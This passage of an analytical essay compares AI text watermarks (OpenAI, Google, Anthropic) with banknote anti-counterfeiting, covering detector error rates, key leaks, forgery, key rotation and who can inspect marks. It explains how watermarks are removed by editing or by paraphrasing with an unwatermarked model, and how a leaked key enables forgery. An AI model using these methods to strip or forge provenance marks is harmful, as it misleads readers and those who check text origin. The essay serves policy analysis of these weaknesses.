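OpenAI has been more open than Anthropic about how well its watermark detector works. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector finds about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it finds only 17%. A writer can therefore remove most of these watermarks with moderate editing, without knowing the key.

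The company also published the scheme in a technical report, and other researchers analysed it within weeks. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes the scheme as combining the green list's randomness with the Gumbel-max method's preservation of the model's probabilities. It finds that this design, which reduces repetitive text, also makes the watermark harder to detect.

OpenAI offers a public tool that checks images and audio for its marks, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). For text, OpenAI is giving researchers access first.

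About 190 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, had signed the EU's Code of Practice by August. Signing is a commitment and does not show that a company has deployed a watermark. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), Dao, Wu and colleagues named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as using watermarks for text. They wrote in November that OpenAI was rolling out textGrain to Codex in the EU. It is unclear whether all eligible ChatGPT text carried it by the 2 December deadline.

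On the day of the deadline, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported that large technology companies were struggling to give people a way to check text. Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal underlies several of these schemes, said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

### False alarms

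Wider access to detectors would help the public only if the detectors rarely flag human writing. Dao and colleagues tested this for several schemes, including textGrain and the version of SynthID-Text that they think providers are most likely to use. They tried 1,000 keys and set each detector to a 1% false-positive rate.

The textGrain detector wrongly flagged about 1% of texts on average, but the rate was considerably higher for some keys. Fernandez and colleagues had also found this problem. An average can hide it. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is still 1%.

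SynthID-Text had a different weakness. Its detector sets its threshold from a sample of unmarked text, so it works only on texts similar to that sample. When Dao and colleagues tried it on Python code, the false-positive rate was too high with every key. Nemecek and colleagues had found that the watermark is barely detectable in code, so a positive result for a computer program may mean very little.

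These tests used the researchers' own versions of the detectors, and the companies may have tuned theirs better. Nemecek and colleagues reported in September that no provider had published how it calibrated its detector. Someone who receives a wrong verdict must therefore challenge it through the company that issued it.

Dao and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence before flagging a text. For most schemes, this means missing only slightly more watermarked text. The remedy works only if designers can calculate the false-positive rate from theory, so it does not fix the SynthID-Text detector that learns its threshold from samples.

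### Leaked keys and forgeries

Neither the review by Nemecek and colleagues nor Desyatirikov's audit reports a confirmed leak of a provider's key or anyone forging a text watermark in public use. This is only weak evidence that no leak or forgery has occurred, because neither work was designed to find such cases and a thief who obtained a key would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Forgers have had little to gain so far, because a forged Claude watermark can deceive only someone who runs Anthropic's detector, and few people have access to it. Forgers could already target a newspaper with access, and forgery will become more useful as Anthropic carries out its plan to let more people use the detector.

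The observation period is also short. By early December, less than four months had passed since Anthropic disclosed its watermark and about 14 weeks since Fable 5.1 appeared. Many of the older models had carried the watermark for less time than that. Gemini's watermark has a record of about two years, but outsiders did not have its key or know how many people had tried to forge or remove it.

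## Where the banknote comparison holds and where it fails

Banknotes have a longer history than text watermarks, but that history can fill gaps in the watermark record only where the two work alike. In their 2004 talk, Murdoch and Laurie compared anti-counterfeiting with computer security. They thought each field could learn from the other, but warned that applying one field's assumptions to the other could do damage. One such assumption is about what an attacker still lacks after learning the secret.

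### Making a banknote and copying a key

A forger who knows exactly how a central bank makes its notes still needs the right materials, equipment and expertise to make one. The National Research Council accepted in 2007 that anyone with all three could duplicate any banknote, so governments choose materials and techniques that are hard to obtain. Murdoch and Laurie gave raised printing and paper watermarks as examples of techniques that are well known but still quite secure. They also thought complexity deters forgers whose equipment is worse than the issuer's.

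Even someone with the genuine plates may be unable to reproduce a hologram. *Security Printing and Seals*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a hologram of Shakespeare that appeared on British bank cards in 1988. The industry wanted a second supplier, so the manufacturer gave a spare set of plates to a large security printer, which could not make acceptable holograms with them.

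A text watermark has no such barrier once someone has its key. A 128-bit key can be written in 32 characters, and anyone who has it and knows the provider's settings can use published code to produce text with a perfect watermark. Copying the key is easy and leaves the original in place, so the provider may not notice. A thief can also share the key with any number of people, while stolen banknote paper runs out.

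The difference shrinks over time, because material barriers become easier to overcome. Seven years after visiting the hologram factory, Ross Anderson bought a similar Shakespeare hologram at a flea market in Singapore. By then, a police expert estimated that more than 100 forgers in China could make passable ones. The National Research Council warned in 2007 that counterfeiters were using the internet to share methods and find speciality materials. It expected casual counterfeiters to eventually learn to copy any printed image viewed in ordinary reflected light.

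Forgers also don't need the genuine process. In the 1990s, a British gang imitated the metal thread in banknotes with a cheap stamping technique and forged tens of millions of pounds. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) advised assuming that every feature has a finite lifetime. A good watermark key does not become weaker over time in this way, because better printers and cheaper materials do not make a 128-bit number easier to guess, but a single leak ends its protection against forgery at once.

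Banknotes can fail suddenly too, when machines do the checking. According to Ross Anderson, designers in theory give a note perhaps 20 unadvertised features. The issuer tells bank staff about some of them, forgers find out, and the issuer reveals more. Once forgers know them all, the issuer replaces the note. But a thief who steals a vending machine and reads its software gets a complete description of the current checks. This may take weeks or months the first time, but after an update the thief could steal another machine and learn the new checks within days.

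The stolen vending machine is the closest banknote precedent for a text detector that anyone can download, because the detector must contain the key to work. A provider can avoid handing out the key by running the detector on its own servers. Central banks have less control over the machines that check their notes, because other businesses own many of them.

### When the holder wants the mark gone

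The National Research Council concluded that the ideal banknote feature deters reproduction and makes the note easier to authenticate. Such a feature does not need to resist removal, because the holder of a genuine note wants to keep its marks. Someone with a watermarked essay may want to remove the watermark, so the closer precedents are the marks that stop copiers and the tracking dots that printers add, both of which a counterfeiter benefits from removing.

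Those precedents are discouraging. In 1993 the National Research Council doubted that copier blocking was a promising first line of defence, because people with electronic skills could probably get round it and many copiers, scanners and printers did not have it.

AI models have the same gap in coverage. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that anyone with even a fairly weak unwatermarked model can remove a watermark by having the model paraphrase the text. The laboratory tests of rewriting largely support this, at least for short texts. The gap will also be hard to close, because people have already downloaded many open models, and anyone who runs one on their own computer can leave out the watermarking step.

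Goedecke also argues that text watermarks depend on obscurity, and that the EU's demand for interoperable marks would force providers to publish their methods. This argument is weaker, because Google published SynthID-Text in 2024 and the EU's Code of Practice lets providers connect their detectors without sharing keys.

Banknote designers accept that they cannot stop everyone. The National Research Council thought in 1993 that professionals could imitate any single feature and probably most combinations of features. Its strategy was to require so many separate tasks that less committed forgers would give up. This could work against people who want to forge a text watermark, because they must collect and analyse thousands of answers. It does little to prevent removal, which may take a single request to another model.

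A watermark can still catch people who do not know about it or do not bother to remove it. Publicity may even help. The National Research Council expected that casual counterfeiters would be more cautious once they knew that copiers hid a serial number on every page. An announced text watermark could discourage some students in the same way, but the effect is likely to be weaker because Claude's watermark does not identify the user and using AI is rarely a crime.

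Other security documents are a better comparison than banknotes when someone alters genuine watermarked text. Ross Anderson writes that most fake travel documents are altered genuine ones, and that alteration is a much bigger problem than copying for cheques. The holograms on credit cards covered only the last four digits of the card number, so criminals could change the other twelve, and in his view the hologram showed only that the card had once been valid.

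Piggyback spoofing exploits the same weakness in a text watermark. Anthropic warns that people may modify marked content or combine it with other material after Claude has processed it. Cheque printers use background inks that run when someone applies a solvent, and Feng and colleagues' second watermark similarly breaks when someone edits the text. But few people have an honest reason to put solvent on a cheque, while editing a draft is normal, so a broken second watermark would be much weaker evidence of fraud than smeared ink.

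### Withdrawing notes and changing keys

An issuer can replace a compromised banknote design and withdraw the old notes, as Portugal did in 1925. People hand in old notes because they receive valid money in exchange. Nobody has a similar reason to exchange an old AI-written report for a copy with a new watermark, and copies of the old one may remain in inboxes, archives and other people's documents. A new key therefore protects only text generated after the change.

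Issuers replace notes more slowly than this comparison suggests. As of 2007, the United States had never recalled or demonetised any of its currency, according to the National Research Council. In 1993 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing estimated that a new feature normally took two to five years to appear on notes, mostly because of testing and competitive contracting. A counterfeiter passed an imitation of the US security thread 18 months after its introduction. In mid-1993, only about half of the $50 and $100 notes in circulation had the thread. A text watermark provider, by contrast, could start using a new key almost immediately.

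The National Research Council also suggested that an issuer could respond faster by putting some visible features into a note without announcing them, then disclosing them once forgers had learned to imitate the others. A private second key, as in the design by Milis and colleagues, gives a text watermark a similar reserve.

A provider that changes keys must keep the old ones to recognise older text. Suppose it changes the key every month and, after a year, tests each text against all twelve. With one key, the detector wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 unmarked texts. Each additional key provides another opportunity for a chance match, so testing twelve may flag up to 12 in 100,000. If the matches are independent, the combined rate is

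1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹² = 0.00011999

or almost exactly 12 in 100,000. In a million unmarked texts, the detector would wrongly flag about 120 instead of 10.

The provider can bring the overall false-positive rate back down by lowering the rate for each key to 1 in 1.2 million. For a 200-token passage with half the vocabulary green, this raises the threshold from 131 green tokens to 134. Marked passages of this length averaged about 160 green tokens in the test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, so the stricter threshold would miss few of them. If the provider knows when the text was generated, it needs to test only that month's key.

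A leaked key causes a more serious problem. Suppose the key for March leaks in September, and a text with March's watermark turns up in December. The watermark can't show whether the model wrote the text in March or someone forged it after the leak. If the provider keeps accepting the March key, forgers can keep using it, but if it stops, it can no longer recognise what its model wrote in March. The EU's Code of Practice may not allow signatories to stop accepting the key. Changing keys monthly at least limits the damage to one month's text, provided the other keys don't leak too.

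Dated records can keep some watermarks useful as evidence after the key leaks. If a newspaper's archive shows that the text existed in June, nobody could have forged it with a key that leaked in September. This works only if the forger could not tamper with the archive and the provider knows when the key first leaked. Someone who copied the key unnoticed in April could have forged the text before the newspaper stored it.

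The archive does the same job as the serial-number records that exposed forged Portuguese and British notes. Murdoch and Laurie noted that an issuer can revoke stolen documents if they are numbered, though this does not always work. A provider cannot revoke individual texts this way, because the watermark does not give each one its own number.

### Who can inspect the mark

In its own comparison with banknotes, Anthropic notes that their watermarks are visible to the naked eye, while readers cannot distinguish watermarked text from ordinary text. That is true of the paper watermark, but banknotes also have features that only machines can read. Because text watermarks are invisible, the public cannot perform the first check.

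Ross Anderson describes three levels of inspection for banknotes. The table shows who could carry out a similar check on a text watermark.

| Level | Banknote | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | A member of the public or a new cashier | Nobody, unless the detector is open |
| Secondary | An experienced bank teller, perhaps with an ultraviolet lamp | An organisation with access to the detector |
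| Tertiary | Experts in the issuer's laboratory | The provider, with all its keys and any records of its output |

A counterfeit banknote usually passes the primary inspection but almost never passes the tertiary one if the issuer has designed the note and the inspection well. The laboratory can examine the paper, the inks and the printing, including details that nobody intended as security features. A text watermark provider can examine only the words, so a forger with the key can pass the provider's inspection unless the provider has another key or a record of what its model wrote.

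The superdollar shows the value of an additional, less public check. According to Ross Anderson, this counterfeit was almost perfect but lacked the right magnetic and infrared features, so large banks' counting machines could detect it.

People who handle banknotes every day also help catch counterfeits. The National Research Council cites interviews with 1,423 people, in which 29% of the cash handlers said they had identified a counterfeit, most often because the note looked or felt suspicious. Readers of AI text can learn to recognize a model's style, but not its watermark.

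However, cash handlers have little incentive to look closely. US law requires anyone who receives a counterfeit to surrender it without compensation, and some people try to pass on a doubtful note instead. A teacher loses nothing by finding a watermark in an essay, and if the detector is wrong, the student suffers rather than the teacher. A false accusation of cheating can also do much more harm than a counterfeit note, whose victim loses only its value. The total losses from counterfeits are small too. People passed about $61 million in counterfeits in 2005, less than 0.01% of the US currency in circulation.

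Ross Anderson advises anyone who may need to rely on a seal in court to ask whether experts other than its maker can testify about it. He cites electronic curfew tags in Britain, whose suppliers made bold claims about their resistance to tampering but refused to let the defence test samples. Terrorism suspects went free when the authorities could no longer justify the orders that restricted them. A student who wanted to challenge a watermark result would face a similar obstacle if the provider kept the detector's error rates private.

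### Law, suppliers and layers

Criminal law protects banknotes even after their features become public. Under the U.S. Code's *Deterrents to Counterfeiting of Obligations and Securities* (2023), possessing paper similar to US currency paper and suitable for making notes is a class B felony unless the Treasury has authorised it, so the police can act before anyone prints a note. The Code also protects features such as inks, watermarks, security threads and optical devices. The government can therefore describe the protected material openly, and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has published a notice that the paper is cream-white with red and blue fibres.

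Text watermarks have much less legal protection than banknotes do. The EU's duty to mark text does not extend to the people who rewrite it. Laws against fraud or the theft of trade secrets may apply to someone who steals a key. Banning the means of removal would be hard, though, because paraphrasing is a normal part of writing and AI models have many legitimate uses, whereas currency paper has few besides printing money.

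Strict control of materials is unusual even for physical security products. A lawyer who had ordered hundreds of company seals told Ross Anderson that the suppliers never checked the orders. The sealed wristbands at Anderson's local swimming pool cost about $8 for a box of 100. Someone who wants to remove a text watermark can get AI models about as easily as those wristbands. A watermark key is easier to control than banknote materials, because a provider can limit it to a few people and systems, while a central bank has to rely on paper mills, ink makers and printers.

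The makers of banknote-checking machines also need some information about the notes. As of 2007, the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing let registered companies examine sample notes before a new series came out, but did not give them the specifications of its features, according to the National Research Council. Each company decided which features its machines would check. A provider could similarly give approved testers samples of watermarked text without the key. But these would be less useful than sample notes, because a secret key is meant to prevent outsiders from building their own detector. The testers would still need access to the provider's detector.

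A banknote has many security features, so forgers who learn to imitate one still have to deal with the others. The National Research Council argued that a single dominant feature would make currency less secure by giving counterfeiters one target. A chatbot's answer can carry fewer features, because signed metadata is lost when the text is copied and pasted.

Adding a second watermark helps less than adding another feature to a banknote. Murdoch and Laurie warned that even banknote features can interfere with each other. Raised printing over a paper watermark makes the watermark harder to see, and a striking hologram may distract people from other checks. Two text watermarks have to share the same word choices, which is why the public key in Milis and colleagues' design provided only half the evidence. The two watermarks may also fail together, because a thief who breaks into one server may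 find both keys, whereas a forger who can imitate a hologram still has to learn to imitate colour-changing ink.
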